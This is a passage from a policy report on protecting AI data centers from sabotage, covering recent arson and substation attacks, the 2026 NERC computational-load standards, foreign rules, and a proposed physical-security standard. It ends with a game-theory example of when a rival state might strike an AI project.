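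A security worker reacted quickly, and employees put out the fire before firefighters arrived. Starlink kept working. The head of Lithuania's crisis center said that a successful attack would probably have caused some disruption, but that other stations were available, according to Daily Baltic's *Police investigate attempted arson of Starlink equipment in Vilnius* (2026).

Lithuania's prime minister said on the day of the fire that Russia was most likely responsible, according to The Brussels Times' *Lithuania accuses Moscow of sabotage attacks* (2026). Eleven days later, police had identified two suspects, who live in Germany and were in custody there. Daily Baltic's *Police identify two suspects in attempted Starlink arson in Vilnius* (2026) reports that the men had no known ties to Lithuania, arrived the day before the fire and left afterward. Police still described links to Russia only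 as possible.

The men's travel is consistent with a job for hire. Officials had warned the company a day or two before the fire, so they may have known more than they made public. But neither fact shows who gave the order. The police were investigating property damage by a method dangerous to the public, an offense that carries up to five years in prison and doesn't require proof that a foreign state was involved.

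An arson attack hit a Starlink station in Poland on September 23. By October Turkish police had made 85 arrests over it, according to DCD's *Turkish police make 85 arrests over last month's arson attack* (2026). The number of arrests suggests that investigators suspected a large network, but it doesn't establish that a government directed the attack. The head of Lithuania's crisis center linked the incident in Vilnius to the Polish fire and another incident in Bulgaria, and called them a Russian attempt to disrupt Starlink and hamper Ukrainian operations. Russia has an obvious motive, and three similar incidents in about a month are unlikely to be a coincidence. It is therefore reasonable to suspect Russian involvement, but the public evidence doesn't yet prove it.

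### Compared with the substation attackers

The people who attacked substations had equally varied reasons, and in the two best-known cases nobody knows what they were.

| Case | Apparent motive | Target | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Metcalf, 2013 | Unknown | Large transmission substation | 17 damaged transformers, few if any customers without power |
| Virginia plot, 2021 | Political uprising | Amazon data center | Arrest before any attack |
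| Moore County, 2022 | Unknown | Two local substations | About 45,000 customers without power, some for days |
| Tacoma, 2022 | Burglary | Four substations | Thousands of customers without power |
| Berlin, 2026 | Opposition to fossil fuels and AI | Power cables | 45,000 homes and 2,000 businesses without power |
| Vilnius, 2026 | Possibly to hinder Ukraine | Starlink equipment | A small fire, no disruption |

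The choice of target mattered more than the attackers' skill. The Metcalf attackers seem to have planned carefully but caused almost no outage, while the Tacoma burglars blacked out thousands of customers with little planning. The grid around Metcalf had other stations to fall back on, as did Starlink.

Motive affects which sites are at risk. Burglars and vandals pick targets near them, so they pose little risk to a remote AI campus. Someone who hates AI may travel to a famous site or attack one being built near their home. A state's proxies go where their employer sends them, which could be any site that matters to a war or a rivalry. They may also be harder to deter, because the people who choose the target don't risk prison themselves.

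People at the site helped in Vilnius, but the response at Metcalf came too late. Guards can save equipment if they notice a fire early, but they can do much less about someone shooting at a transformer from outside the fence.

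## Rules that reached data centers in 2026

Regulators wanted the first federal grid standards for data centers because data centers were disturbing the grid by disconnecting too suddenly, not because of attacks. On July 16, 2026, FERC ordered NERC to write the standards, and NERC sent its proposal in November, according to *NERC, PJM Advance Computational Load Reliability Requirements* (Patel, 2026). The standards were not yet in force in early December.

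### When data centers all disconnect at once

A fault on a transmission line lowers the voltage nearby until equipment isolates the fault, usually within a fraction of a second. Data centers may switch to backup power in response. Neighboring sites are exposed to the same dip and often have similar equipment, so many can disconnect from the grid at the same time.

When they disconnect, the grid has surplus power, and its frequency rises above the normal 60 hertz. The initial rate of increase equals the surplus power times 60, divided by twice the energy stored in the spinning generators. For example, if 3 gigawatts (GW) of demand disappears from a grid whose generators store 240 gigawatt-seconds, the frequency rises by 3 × 60 ÷ 480, or 0.375 hertz per second. It passes 60.4 hertz in just over a second unless something slows it.

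ERCOT, which runs most of the Texas grid, has set its upper frequency limit at 60.4 hertz because some generators cannot withstand 60.6, according to NERC's *Risk Mitigation for Emerging Large Loads* (2026). Generators may disconnect above their limits to avoid damage, which can suddenly turn a power surplus into a shortage.

AI training can also make power demand swing, because the chips in a campus work in step. NERC warns that swings at 0.1 to 2 cycles per second can match the grid's natural frequencies and spread over a wide area. Developers can reduce these swings with software or energy storage in the racks.

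In one widely discussed case, about 1,500 MW of data center demand in northern Virginia disconnected after a transmission disturbance. DNV's *FERC Order RD26-7-000*, an article by an energy consultancy, lists this among the events behind FERC's order. It also mistakenly includes a larger event from July 22, 2026, six days after the order. In that event, data centers using nearly 3.9 GW in the area run by PJM switched to their own generators after a routine disturbance, the largest such transfer in PJM's history, according to PJM (2026). Operators kept the grid stable.

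### The July order

In October 2025 the Energy Secretary told FERC to consider new rules for connecting very large customers to the grid. NERC supported quick action and announced in March 2026 that it would write initial standards for data centers by the end of the year. FERC's *Reliability Standard(s) Pertaining to Computational Load Integration* (2026) made that timetable mandatory. FERC wanted "greater certainty than provided by voluntary timelines" and cited several disturbances that data centers and similar sites had caused or worsened.

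The order calls this kind of demand "computational load," which NERC's project request defined as the power used by information technology equipment such as servers, storage and networking hardware. NERC must file its first standards and accompanying definitions by December 31, 2026. FERC expects the rules for registering data center companies by the same date. NERC must file a plan for a second phase of standards by March 1, 2027.

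FERC left most of the content of the standards to NERC, asking only that the first phase cover "essential actions" to reduce the known risks to the grid. The order contains nothing about sabotage, guards or fences. It also places no duties directly on data centers, as Wilson, Li and Grostefon (2026) explain in *FERC Orders New Reliability Standards for Data Centers and Other Computational Loads*.

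NERC had already issued grid companies its highest level of alert in May, with seven actions on matters such as modeling, monitoring and operating computational loads. ReliabilityFirst's *CMEP Monthly Update Letter May 2026* (2026) lists the companies that had to respond by August 3, all of them planners, owners or operators of the grid.

### Who would have to register

NERC can enforce its standards only against companies on its register, and data centers have not had to register. *Interconnection Processes for Large Loads* (2026), a report by ESIG, a group of grid specialists, notes that no NERC standard applied to data centers, although a 1 GW data center can affect the grid far more than a 20 MW wind farm.

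On August 19, NERC (2026) proposed two new kinds of registered company. A Computational Load Owner owns and maintains a site, and a Computational Load Operator runs it. The proposal covers sites used mainly for AI, cryptocurrency mining, software services or other data center work.

The threshold is a total connected load of at least 50 MW, supplied through equipment connected at 100 kV or more. The total includes the load at all of a site's connection points, so a company could not avoid registration by splitting a 60 MW site among three 20 MW connections.

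NERC's first proposal, in April, would have set thresholds of 20 MW and 60 kV, but NERC raised both after receiving comments. *NERC Computational Load Standards* (Brinckman, 2026) reports NERC's estimate that the 50 MW threshold would cover 86 percent of the data center demand expected by the end of 2027, compared with 80 percent at the 75 MW threshold that Texas uses. Brinckman works for CenterPoint Energy, a Houston utility.

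Every frontier training campus that takes power from the grid is likely to qualify, since the largest are already near or above 1,000 MW. A campus with no grid connection would not. Smaller sites in an inference fleet would also be exempt, even if the whole fleet used several gigawatts. An AI developer that only rented computing in someone else's building might not count as the building's owner or operator, in which case the landlord would have the duties.

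Public comment on the registration proposal closed on September 18. The standards had passed NERC's final ballot by mid-October (Patel, 2026, *NERC Reliability Standards for Data Centers and Crypto Loads Pass Final Ballot*), but they still needed approval from NERC's board and federal regulators (Walton, 2026, *Reliability standards for AI data centers, crypto miners move closer to adoption*). Brinckman estimated in August that FERC would approve the package in early 2027.

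### What the first three standards require

*NERC Computational Load Update* (Meier, 2026), a presentation by an ERCOT employee, summarizes the August drafts. Under CLO-001, grid planners must study how a new data center would affect the network. The owner must tell them when the site will disconnect, how it will reconnect and what its computers are expected to do, and must update this information at least every 13 months.

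CLO-002 covers daily operation. Grid operators specify the data they need, and data centers must provide it and follow operating instructions. Both sides must also have a way to communicate with each other and notice if it fails.

CLO-003 requires equipment that records electrical faults and the opening and closing of circuit breakers. The "protection coordination" in its title refers to setting relays and breakers so that they work properly with the grid's, not to protecting the building from intruders.

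NERC wrote the standards quickly by borrowing from existing ones. Its standards committee authorized the project in March, and the final ballot ended about seven months later. The rewrite of CIP-014 took about three years. Brinckman lists 12 existing standards that NERC took language from, none of them in the family that covers physical and cyber security.

None of the three drafts Meier describes would have required data centers to stay connected on July 22. NERC has left that requirement, called ride-through, for its second phase. But on November 16, PJM asked FERC to approve ride-through rules for computational loads of 50 MW or more in its area, starting on January 16, 2027. New sites would have to comply before they could operate, and existing ones would generally have a year. PJM says the rules would have reduced the effects of the July event if data centers had been following them.

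### Whether any of this protects the data center

The new standards protect the grid from data centers. They would make an attack on a data center less dangerous to its neighbors, because grid operators would know more about what happens when a large site stops drawing power, but they would not make the attack harder to carry out.

Protecting a data center can conflict with protecting the grid. If an attack on a substation makes the voltage fluctuate, switching to generators immediately is safest for the data center's equipment. Ride-through rules would require the site to stay connected through brief disturbances to protect the wider grid. This seems fair to ask of a gigawatt customer, provided the limits let it disconnect before its hardware is damaged.

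The new records might help a little after an attack, for example by showing which breaker opened first. But the information collected under CLO-001 includes what a site's computers are for and when they disconnect, which could help a rival's spies identify a training campus. Grid companies will have to guard it carefully.

| Rule | Who must act | Status in early December 2026 | Does it protect a data center from attack? |
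|---|---|---|---|
| FERC's July order | NERC | In force | No |
| NERC's first three standards | Data centers above the threshold, and grid companies | Awaiting FERC's decision | No |
| PJM's ride-through rules | Computational loads of 50 MW or more in PJM's area | Awaiting FERC's decision | No |
| NERC's May 2026 guideline | Nobody, as it is voluntary | Published | It recommends protection |
| CIP-014 | Owners and operators of critical transmission substations and their control centers | In force | Only indirectly, if the substation that feeds the site is critical to the grid |

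NERC's *Assessment of Gaps in Existing Practices, Requirements, and Reliability Standards* (2026), a March white paper by a working group, says that the standards set no minimum level of security for most large customers. The group found no requirement for these sites to vet employees or report attacks, and it listed the lack of a design basis threat as a possible gap at some of them. It also suggested that CIP-014 might need more specific minimum protections, an idea that NERC had rejected in 2023.

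Two months later the group published the guideline, which Henry's *Large Loads Reliability Guideline* describes as voluntary. It advises utilities and data center owners to assess, along the lines of CIP-014, the consequences of an attack on the substation connecting a new site. They should then harden important equipment, look for separate routes for power and communications, and agree on how to replace parts that take a long time to obtain. The guideline also recommends that cameras at the connection point feed into the utility's security center and that both companies plan their response with the local police.

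This advice is sensible, and a utility could make some of it binding by writing it into a data center's connection contract. However, the guideline mostly covers the connection and the equipment that affects the grid, with little on cooling plants, checkpoints or the halls where the chips are.

NERC may eventually go further and set a security standard. Meier reports that the working group has sent a proposal for one, and a related white paper, to NERC's security specialists. FERC and NERC have legal authority over the reliability of the bulk power system, so they could probably require protection at a data center whose sudden loss would endanger the grid. But they would have trouble justifying a rule meant only to keep a training run going.

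### Critical infrastructure in name

Since 2001, US law has defined critical infrastructure as systems and assets so vital that losing them would seriously harm national security, the economy, or public health or safety. A large data center could fit that definition. The 2024 presidential memorandum that sets out federal policy lists 16 critical sectors. Data centers are not a separate sector, but many belong to the information technology or communications sectors.

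Critical infrastructure status mostly brings help. CISA shares warnings, offers security assessments and runs exercises, but it cannot order a data center to build a wall. A 2022 law directs the agency to make critical infrastructure companies report serious cyberattacks within 72 hours, but that requirement would not cover gunfire at a transformer. Binding physical-security duties, such as those at nuclear plants and ports, come from separate laws. High-risk chemical plants also had such duties until July 2023, when Congress let the program that imposed them expire. Giving data centers their own sector would therefore raise their priority within the government without requiring any particular protection.

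Congress, like AI developers, has focused more on theft than on sabotage. The Advanced AI Security Readiness Act, a House bill introduced in June 2025, proposed that the National Security Agency write a playbook for defending advanced AI against foreign theft. The defense authorization act signed that December directed the Defense Department to develop a framework of cyber and physical security standards for the AI it buys. The framework could influence the whole industry, since several leading developers want military contracts, but it creates duties only for contractors.

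### Europe and Britain

The European Union already has binding rules on the physical security of data centers. Its 2022 cybersecurity directive, NIS2, covers companies that provide data center services, and a 2024 regulation requires them to control their perimeters, prepare for physical threats and protect their power supply. The maximum fine for companies in the directive's higher category must be at least €10 million or 2 percent of worldwide revenue, whichever is greater.

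NIS2's preamble excludes data centers that a company runs for its own purposes. A firm that rents out space to AI developers is covered, but a developer training models in its own building might not be, at least for that activity. A separate EU directive on the resilience of critical services deals with terrorism and other hostile acts, but it exempts digital infrastructure from most of its duties because NIS2 already applies there.

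Britain declared data centers critical national infrastructure in September 2024. As in the United States, the label brought government support rather than new duties. A bill introduced in November 2025, mainly about cybersecurity, proposed duties for data centers of 1 MW or more, or 10 MW or more for those serving only their owner. Those thresholds are far lower than NERC's because the bill covers data centers for the services that depend on them, not for their effect on the grid.

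### Objections to a mandate

Industry comments have already shaped the grid rules. Besides raising the registration threshold, NERC's drafters proposed removing data centers from two older standards on grid connections, so that a company would not face two penalties for the same failure. They also left technical details out of the first phase because the technology is changing and regions differ.

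Utilities objected to minimum protections for substations, arguing that sites differ, threats change faster than rules, and the money might do more good if spent on spare equipment. A physical-security mandate for data centers would face the same objections. The first two apply at least as well to data centers, whose designs change with each generation of chips.

The objection about cost is much weaker. When a utility builds a wall, households pay for it through their bills, but an AI company would pay for its own. Half a percent of the $30 billion planned for the Abu Dhabi site would be $150 million, more than Pacific Gas and Electric said it would spend over three years to protect its substations after Metcalf.

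## A physical-security standard for training and inference sites

An AI company can afford to protect its sites, but US guidance doesn't yet specify how much protection is enough. *AI Data Center Security Analysis* (Guo and Tomlinson, 2026), a draft from the National Institute of Standards and Technology, covers only the computing environment and leaves the perimeter, the buildings, the power and cooling controls, and the staff to a separate initiative. Private companies don't have to follow the draft.

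A standard for AI sites could follow the same steps as CIP-014, from choosing which sites to cover to outside review. But it would need to define the attacker, set minimum protections and stop owners from picking their own reviewers.

### Which sites to cover

Losing a critical substation harms the public at once, but the harm from losing a training campus falls mainly on the developer, because customers keep using finished models that run elsewhere. An owner with billions of dollars at stake has a strong reason to protect the campus even if no law requires it.

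*Governance Approaches to Securing Frontier AI* (Mitch, Malone and colleagues, 2025), written for RAND, compares security rules in several US industries. It identifies three reasons for creating such rules: one careless company could endanger a shared system, an accident or attack could be catastrophic for outsiders, or companies held sensitive data. The grid is an example of the first, and chemical plants are an example of the second, since more than 89 million Americans live or work within two miles of a high-risk site.

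None of these reasons applies well to sabotage of a training campus, which doesn't stop other developers' work or poison people nearby. Theft is different, because a thief could use a stolen model against people who had no say in how well the developer guarded it. According to *Accelerating AI Data Center Security*, a report by the think tank IAPS, companies are likely to underinvest in security because they don't bear all the costs of a breach. That argument applies to sabotage only if other people depend on the site.

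The US public sector increasingly relies on AI for important decisions. American Security Project's *Securing the Stack* (2026) counts more than 440 "high-impact" uses, in which a model's output is the main basis for such decisions. These uses rely on finished models, so the case for a mandate is stronger for inference fleets than for training sites, even though a rival state might find a training campus a more tempting target.

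The Congressional Research Service's *Critical Infrastructure* distinguishes between protecting individual assets and protecting the functions they serve. Unlike CIP-014, which starts with assets, a standard for AI sites should start with functions. A regulator would list the essential services that rely on AI, and each service provider would identify the data centers it needs. The standard could then cover a 30 MW site that handles emergency calls, which NERC's 50 MW threshold would miss, and exclude a much larger site that generates advertisements.

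Mitch and colleagues sketch a mandatory AI security program that would assign developers to tiers by the amount of computing used in training. That makes sense for theft, because training compute roughly indicates how dangerous a stolen model could be. But it is a poor guide to who would be harmed if a particular building stopped working.

Sites that support essential services should have to meet the full standard. A training campus that does not support them could have lighter duties, such as keeping a recovery plan and reporting attacks. Its lenders, insurers and customers could still demand more. If the government decides that a campus is vital to national security, it could require full protection by contract and pay part of the cost.

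The standard should also cover the substation that feeds a site, whoever owns it. The developer, its landlord and the local utility could divide the duties in writing, as owners of shared substations must under CIP-014-4.

### Measuring the loss

Damage to an AI site is simpler to measure than grid stability. It can be measured as the share of computing capacity lost multiplied by the number of days needed to restore it. A site that loses half its capacity for ten days loses the equivalent of five full days of computing.

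A hypothetical developer has one training campus and ten equal inference sites. The campus saves a checkpoint every hour. If it loses power for six hours, it loses those six hours of training and up to one hour of earlier work, or about 0.3 days in total, plus the time to restart.

Now suppose attackers destroy the campus's transformers. The developer pays extra to get ahead of other buyers and has new ones running in nine months. The checkpoints are safe, but the campus has lost 270 days, about 900 times as much time as in the power cut. Keeping spares that crews could install in 30 days would have reduced the loss to 30 days.

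The inference fleet has ten equal sites and runs at 80 percent of capacity. If it loses one site, it can still meet demand with capacity to spare. Losing two leaves exactly enough capacity, and losing three forces it to turn away one request in eight.

| Event | Capacity lost | Days to restore | Loss in full days of computing | Demand the fleet can't meet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Six-hour power cut at the campus | 100% | 0.25 | About 0.3, including lost work | Not applicable |
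| Destroyed campus transformers, no spares | 100% | 270 | 270 | Not applicable |
| Destroyed campus transformers, with spares | 100% | 30 | 30 | Not applicable |
| One inference site out of ten destroyed | 10% | 270 | 27 | None |
| Three inference sites out of ten destroyed | 30% | 270 | 81 | 12.5% |

The owner loses money in every case, but the fleet's users notice only when three sites are lost. The standard for a fleet should therefore also measure unmet demand, because that is what harms the public.

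The order in which a developer serves its users matters as much as its capacity. If essential services make up 2 of the 8 units of demand and the developer serves them first, the fleet could lose eight of its ten sites and still meet that demand, but only if the remaining two have the right models, data and network links. This arrangement might help a hospital more than a wall around every site would, and a developer could test it in an afternoon.

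The fleet calculation also makes coordinated attacks easier to study. Ten inference sites form only 120 groups of three, while the grid's critical substations form more than a million, and each group of sites requires only simple arithmetic. The standard could therefore require developers to study the loss of several sites at once.

The measure doesn't account for permanent data loss, which new hardware can't reverse, as Amazon's customers in the Gulf found. The standard therefore needs a separate test of whether the owner can restore its data from a distant copy. The measure also depends on the owner's estimate of the repair time, which may be too optimistic. *The New Front Line* (Kleyman, 2026) describes a trade survey in which 15 percent of respondents reported outages tied directly to supply-chain delays. A reviewer should ask to see the supply contracts.

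### Which attacker to plan for

The Nuclear Regulatory Commission sets the design basis threat for US nuclear plants, which describes the attack they must be able to defend against. Kroll, a risk consultancy, explains in *Securing Low-Carbon AI* (2025) that planners treat this attack as certain to happen. Engineers can estimate how often a pump will fail, but nobody has a good way to estimate how often an intelligent attacker will strike. Kroll thinks every critical sector would benefit from a design basis threat if it had the expertise to write one.

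The NRC also limits what a private company has to withstand. A plant must be able to stop the attackers in its design basis threat, but under the NRC's *Attacks and destructive acts by enemies of the United States* (1967), a license applicant does not have to design the plant against attack by an enemy of the United States, "whether a foreign government or other person."

AI sites need a similar limit, and it would be better to base it on the attackers' means than on who sent them. Guards can't tell whether an arsonist works for a foreign government, and the police may still not know weeks later. Owners of essential sites would prepare for a small organized group with rifles, incendiaries, small drones and help from an insider, and assume that it could strike more than one site on the same night. Governments would deal with missiles and military drones, although owners would still need a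 plan for recovering from such attacks.

A design basis threat can become outdated. Before September 11, 2001, nuclear security planners worried mainly about vehicle bombs and armed ground attacks, according to the Union of Concerned Scientists' *The NRC is Regulating Nuclear Security like it's September 10, 2001*. Guards could not stop a hijacked airliner, so in 2009 the NRC required applicants for new reactors to assess how their designs would cope with a crash. Morgan Lewis' *NRC Moves to (Again) Sunset Aircraft Impact Assessment Rule* (2026) reports that the NRC has since given that rule a conditional expiry date.

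The design basis threat for AI sites should include small drones from the start. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *NRC Decision Leaves U.S. Nuclear Plants Vulnerable to Terrorist Drones* criticizes the Nuclear Regulatory Commission for leaving them out of the one for reactors. The group accepts that small drones alone probably couldn't do major damage to a reactor's safety equipment, but points out that they could help attackers on the ground. Data centers are less robust than reactors, and much of their power and cooling equipment is outdoors. The government should review the design basis threat for AI sites every two years and after any serious attack.

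### Matching protection to the attacker

A standard can specify equipment, such as a fence of a certain height, or a result the owner must achieve. Mitch and colleagues give the example of a university building that stores dangerous chemicals. A wall around the campus would be absurd, but better locks on the building might be enough.

The US chemical-site program, known as CFATS, covered sites that held certain quantities of high-risk chemicals. It set 18 performance standards, such as deterring theft and controlling access, and let each site choose how to meet them. Each site wrote a plan, and the government reviewed whether it was good enough. CIP-014 gives owners similar freedom, but the government doesn't judge each plan.

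The chemical program is the better model for AI sites. Three minimum results would cover most of what matters:

- Responders can reach the outdoor power and cooling equipment before an intruder can do serious damage.
- The site, or others that can take over its work, can restore essential services within a fixed time after losing any one group of shared equipment.
- The owner can restore its models and data from a copy far from the site.

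An inspector can test the first result with a stopwatch. If an intruder needs six minutes to get from the first alarm to the transformers and the responders need ten, the site fails. The owner could then put sensors farther out, add barriers or station guards closer, whichever is cheapest. The owner also needs solid screens against gunfire from outside the fence, and a way to replace damaged equipment.

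| Measure | Useful against | Main limitation |
|---|---|---|
| Fences and vehicle barriers | Vandals, thieves, lone attackers | Do nothing about insiders or drones |
| Solid screens around equipment | People shooting from outside | May not withstand heavier weapons |
| Detection and guards | Lone attackers, small groups | Help only if responders arrive in time |
| Vetting and escorts | Insiders, infiltrators | Slow at sites with many contractors |
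| Drone detection | Small drones | Gives a warning but doesn't stop the drone |
| Spare transformers and cooling parts | Any attacker, if stored elsewhere | Don't prevent the interruption |
| Distant backups | Any attacker who destroys data | Create more copies to steal |
| Spare capacity at other sites | Any attacker, including armed forces | Expensive, and difficult to use for training |
| Air defense | Armed forces | Only a state can provide it |

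The utilities' argument for spending on recovery rather than physical barriers is even stronger for inference fleets, which can move work between cities within minutes. For a training campus, spare power transformers probably deserve priority over almost everything except basic perimeter security.

A standard should require background checks for people with access to AI data centers, including electricians and cooling technicians. These checks would be a cheap early step, and the American Security Project found no federal requirement for them.

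Ordinary data centers already handle power cuts well. When a fire shut down London's North Hyde substation in March 2025, the data centers connected to it stayed online, according to Kroll, while Heathrow Airport suffered major disruption. The airport had decided that extra connections cost too much, given how unlikely such a failure was. A gigawatt campus without full backup power would be vulnerable to a substation failure, much as Heathrow was.

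### What protection would cost

Good figures on the cost of securing AI data centers are scarce. The American Security Project estimates that they need at least $2 billion more in cyber and physical defenses by 2030. The group cites a commercial guide to data center prices, so the figure is little more than a guess. The $2 billion equals 0.4 percent of the additional $500 billion that the group wants invested in computing over the same period.

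The cost of an idle campus gives a better idea of what protection is worth. BlackRock's chief executive, Larry Fink, put the investment in a one-gigawatt data center at $50 billion to $75 billion, according to the Daily Caller News Foundation. If the hypothetical campus cost $50 billion and its owner writes that off evenly over five years, each idle day wastes about $27 million. Spare transformers that saved 240 days would save about $6.6 billion. Even if the chance of such an attack were one in a thousand each year, the owner could justify spending $6.6 million a year on spares. The estimate is rough, partly because buildings last longer than five years, but it leaves out the value of spares after accidental failures.

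Duplicating everything is much harder to justify. The most fault-tolerant design that the American Security Project describes has two complete sets of power, cooling and AI hardware, which would cost roughly another $50 billion for this campus. A developer would do that only if the second set could do other useful work in the meantime, which would amount to building a second campus. In *When the Cloud Becomes a Target*, Amoah, Bazilian and Matisek (2026) want governments to prioritize geographic dispersion. That is affordable for inference, since a growing developer has to build new sites anyway and can put them in different regions.

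IAPS proposes introducing a standard in phases, starting with current good practice and moving toward protection against attacks by states. Guards and vetting can be phased in this way, but decisions about where to put transformers and cooling equipment should come in the first phase, because moving this equipment later could mean shutting down the site.

### Drones and the limits of private defense

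A US data center owner can watch a drone approach but generally can't legally stop it. Facilities Dive explains that federal law treats drones as aircraft, so interfering with one has been illegal for almost everyone. *Navigating the SAFER SKIES Act*, from the security consultancy Guidepost Solutions, adds that wiretap laws and federal control of the airspace were also legal obstacles to jamming a drone or taking it over. According to the NRC, even guards at nuclear plants have no authority to shoot drones down.

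Congress loosened these limits in December 2025, but not for companies. The SAFER SKIES Act extended counter-drone powers to state, local, tribal and territorial police and to corrections officials, according to the Federal Communications Commission (FCC). On July 1, 2026, the Justice and Homeland Security departments issued an interim rule to implement the act. Davis Wright Tremaine's *CTIA Seeks Reconsideration of Four C-UAS Actions* (2026) reports that the wireless industry's trade group has challenged the FCC's interpretation of the ban on interfering with radio communications, so part of the legal basis is still in dispute.

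Owners may later get more authority to counter drones. *SAFER SKIES Act Expands Domestic Counter-Drone Authority*, by the law firm Woods Rogers, says that federal agencies must report to Congress on whether police can protect critical infrastructure from drones and, if not, how to extend the authority to owners. A bill introduced in 2026 would give private owners of critical infrastructure that authority directly.

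Letting guards jam drones would be risky because jamming can disrupt other people's communications, and a guard would have seconds to decide whether a drone belonged to an attacker or a hobbyist. But the largest AI sites may be far from the nearest police officer trained and equipped to do it. A sensible compromise would be to station trained police at the few sites that most need them and have the owners pay.

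Owners can reduce the risk from drones without interfering with them. They can put vulnerable equipment under cover, keep shared equipment apart so that one hit can't disable all of it, and agree with the police in advance on who will respond. Kleyman recommends a drone risk assessment for every site, with legal advice on which detection technology the owner may use.

Only a state can provide air defense, intelligence about foreign plots and the threat of retaliation. Some governments are starting to consider how they should protect privately owned sites. Britain's 2025 defense review recommended that the military develop options for protecting infrastructure in a crisis, including a new reserve force, and present plans by December 2026. A US standard for AI sites should specify what the government will do. Otherwise companies may spend heavily on defenses against attacks they can't stop,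 or assume that the military will protect sites it has no plan to defend.

### Who should do the checking

Mitch and colleagues found strong evidence against relying on companies to assess themselves. US health regulators relied on self-assessment for years, and when they began auditing a sample of health care organizations, they found widespread failures to comply. Defense contractors also vouched for their own cybersecurity until audits in 2019 found that some lacked basic protections.

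The nuclear industry has gone further by staging mock attacks. The NRC has run these exercises since 1991, with a team playing the attackers described in the design basis threat. A mock attack can reveal problems that are easy to miss in a written plan, such as a guard post with a poor view or two teams that can't reach each other by radio.

That model is weakening. In April 2026 the commissioners voted to phase out NRC-led exercises by 2028, as Nuclear News' *NRC approves overhaul of FOF inspections, baseline security programs* (2026) reports. Plant owners will then run the exercises while the NRC observes. The agency's staff had recommended two exercises but will observe only one under the approved plan. This will presumably save money, but an owner has little reason to design an exercise that its own guards might fail.

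In June the agency also proposed replacing many of its detailed security rules with performance-based ones, which it said would reduce unnecessary burdens while maintaining strong protection (NRC, 2026). In the Union of Concerned Scientists' *US Nuclear Power Plant Vulnerability to Terrorism Exacerbated by Sweeping Proposed Changes* (2026), the physicist Edwin Lyman objects that plants could dismiss their armed responders and depend on local police, who might arrive too late. Performance-based rules can work well, but they depend on realistic tests, so loosening both at the same time is risky.

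For AI sites, the government should choose the reviewers and run the exercises itself. This would be manageable because there are so few frontier developers, as Mitch and colleagues note. An agency with a few dozen inspectors could visit every essential site, whereas FERC relies on a sample of grid companies.

AI developers could also run a test that has no nuclear equivalent. An inspector could pick a day, declare one site lost and watch the developer restore its services elsewhere. For a training campus, the developer could load a checkpoint stored at a distant site onto other machines and show that the run continues correctly. Both tests would use some expensive computing time, but neither requires a simulated break-in.

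### When a site fails

Mitch and colleagues found that regulators in other industries usually give a company time to correct a problem and save penalties for serious, repeated or willful violations. Regulators could treat AI sites the same way, with a firm deadline for the correction and a second inspection.

Even the $10 million grid fine reported in 2019 would equal the cost of only about nine hours of idle time at the hypothetical campus. To have much effect, a fine for an AI site would have to grow with the size of the site or the length of the delay.

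The NRC can suspend or revoke a plant's license. The AI program that Mitch and colleagues sketch would likewise allow regulators to suspend operations and publicly name companies that don't comply. Those penalties are reasonable when a site is poorly protected against theft, because a site that isn't running is harder to steal from and customers deserve a warning, but they work badly for sabotage. Shutting down a site causes the interruption the standard is meant to prevent, and naming it points attackers to it. It would be better to stop the owner from taking on new essential services until it fixes the problem, and to move existing ones elsewhere if the repair takes too long.

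The chemical program was well designed, but it still lapsed in 2023. *US communities face uncertainties as federal data center law expires* (Udinmwen, 2026) reported in June that a law on the security of federal data centers was also close to expiring, with no replacement in sight. A law for AI sites should have no expiry date. Government contracts could include the same requirements as a fallback, though they would bind only companies that want the government's business.

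### What to keep secret

The locations of the largest AI sites can't be kept secret. Kleyman notes that people openly discuss their locations, power use and chip counts, and anyone can find a gigawatt campus on a satellite image. But permit applications and utility filings may also describe how equipment is arranged and what backup systems it has. Neighbors need to know about noise, water, emissions and fire risks, but rarely need a detailed electrical diagram. Local officials could review these diagrams without posting them online.

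A new standard could make this problem worse by producing a file on each site's weaknesses. Owners of AI sites should keep this evidence on their own premises, as grid owners do under CIP-014, especially response times, the locations of spares and the results of exercises.

Secrecy also makes it harder to notice when a regulator is doing a poor job. NRC staff discussed the design basis threat with the nuclear industry's trade group in a closed meeting in February 2026 (Simonian, 2026, *Summary of February 05, 2026, Closed Meeting with the Nuclear Energy Institute*). Keeping the details from attackers is sensible, but it also prevents the public from knowing whether the industry has persuaded the agency to plan for a weaker attacker. Mitch and colleagues could not determine which security programs worked best, partly because so little performance data is public.

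Independent reviewers with security clearances can fill part of this gap. Government auditors did this for the chemical program and found that officials had not updated its cybersecurity guidance in more than ten years. Similar auditors could examine the design basis threat for AI sites and a sample of inspection reports, then publish their conclusions without the details.

The regulator should also publish annual figures on covered sites, failed exercises, average repair times and penalties, but even totals can reveal too much when there are so few sites. If the standard covered only eight training campuses and one failed an exercise, an attacker would have only eight sites to investigate. Publishing the figures a year late, after owners had fixed the problems, would reduce that risk.

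## Whether the risk of sabotage makes a race between states less stable

Better protection makes an AI site harder to damage, but it can alarm a rival government that was counting on being able to stop the project later. If the rival thinks it is losing that chance, it may attack before the protection is finished. The danger depends on what the rival fears, what it would lose by attacking and how long it can safely wait.

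### An example of striking first

A made-up example shows how these factors interact. Its numbers are only illustrative, and nobody knows the real ones.

In a hypothetical race, a state thinks there is a 30 percent chance that a rival's AI project will give the rival a decisive advantage, in which case the state would lose 100 points. A strike on the project works half the time. The state loses 10 points to retaliation whether or not the strike works. The payoff from striking is measured against never striking, which counts as zero.

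A strike now prevents the loss of 100 points only if the threat is real, which has a 30 percent chance, and the strike works, which has a 50 percent chance. Retaliation takes away 10 points either way, so striking now is worth 0.3 × 0.5 × 100 − 10 = 5. If the state can instead wait to learn whether the threat is real, it will strike only if it is, and that strike is worth 0.5 × 100 − 10 = 40. Waiting is therefore worth 0.3 × 40 = 12, so the state waits. It gains 7 points over striking now because it avoids retaliation for attacking a harmless project.

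Now the rival starts hardening its sites, and the state expects that by the time it learns whether the project is harmless, a strike will work only 20 percent of the time. Waiting is now worth 0.3 × (20 − 10) = 3, while a strike today is still worth 5, so the state attacks even though it thinks the project is probably harmless. Once the hardening is complete, an immediate strike is worth 0.3 × 20 − 10 = −4, and waiting is better again.

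| Rival's sites | Strike now | Wait and see | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unprotected, with no plans to change | 5 | 12 | Wait |
| Unprotected, but hardening has begun | 5 | 3 | Strike |
| Hardened | −4 | 3 | Wait |

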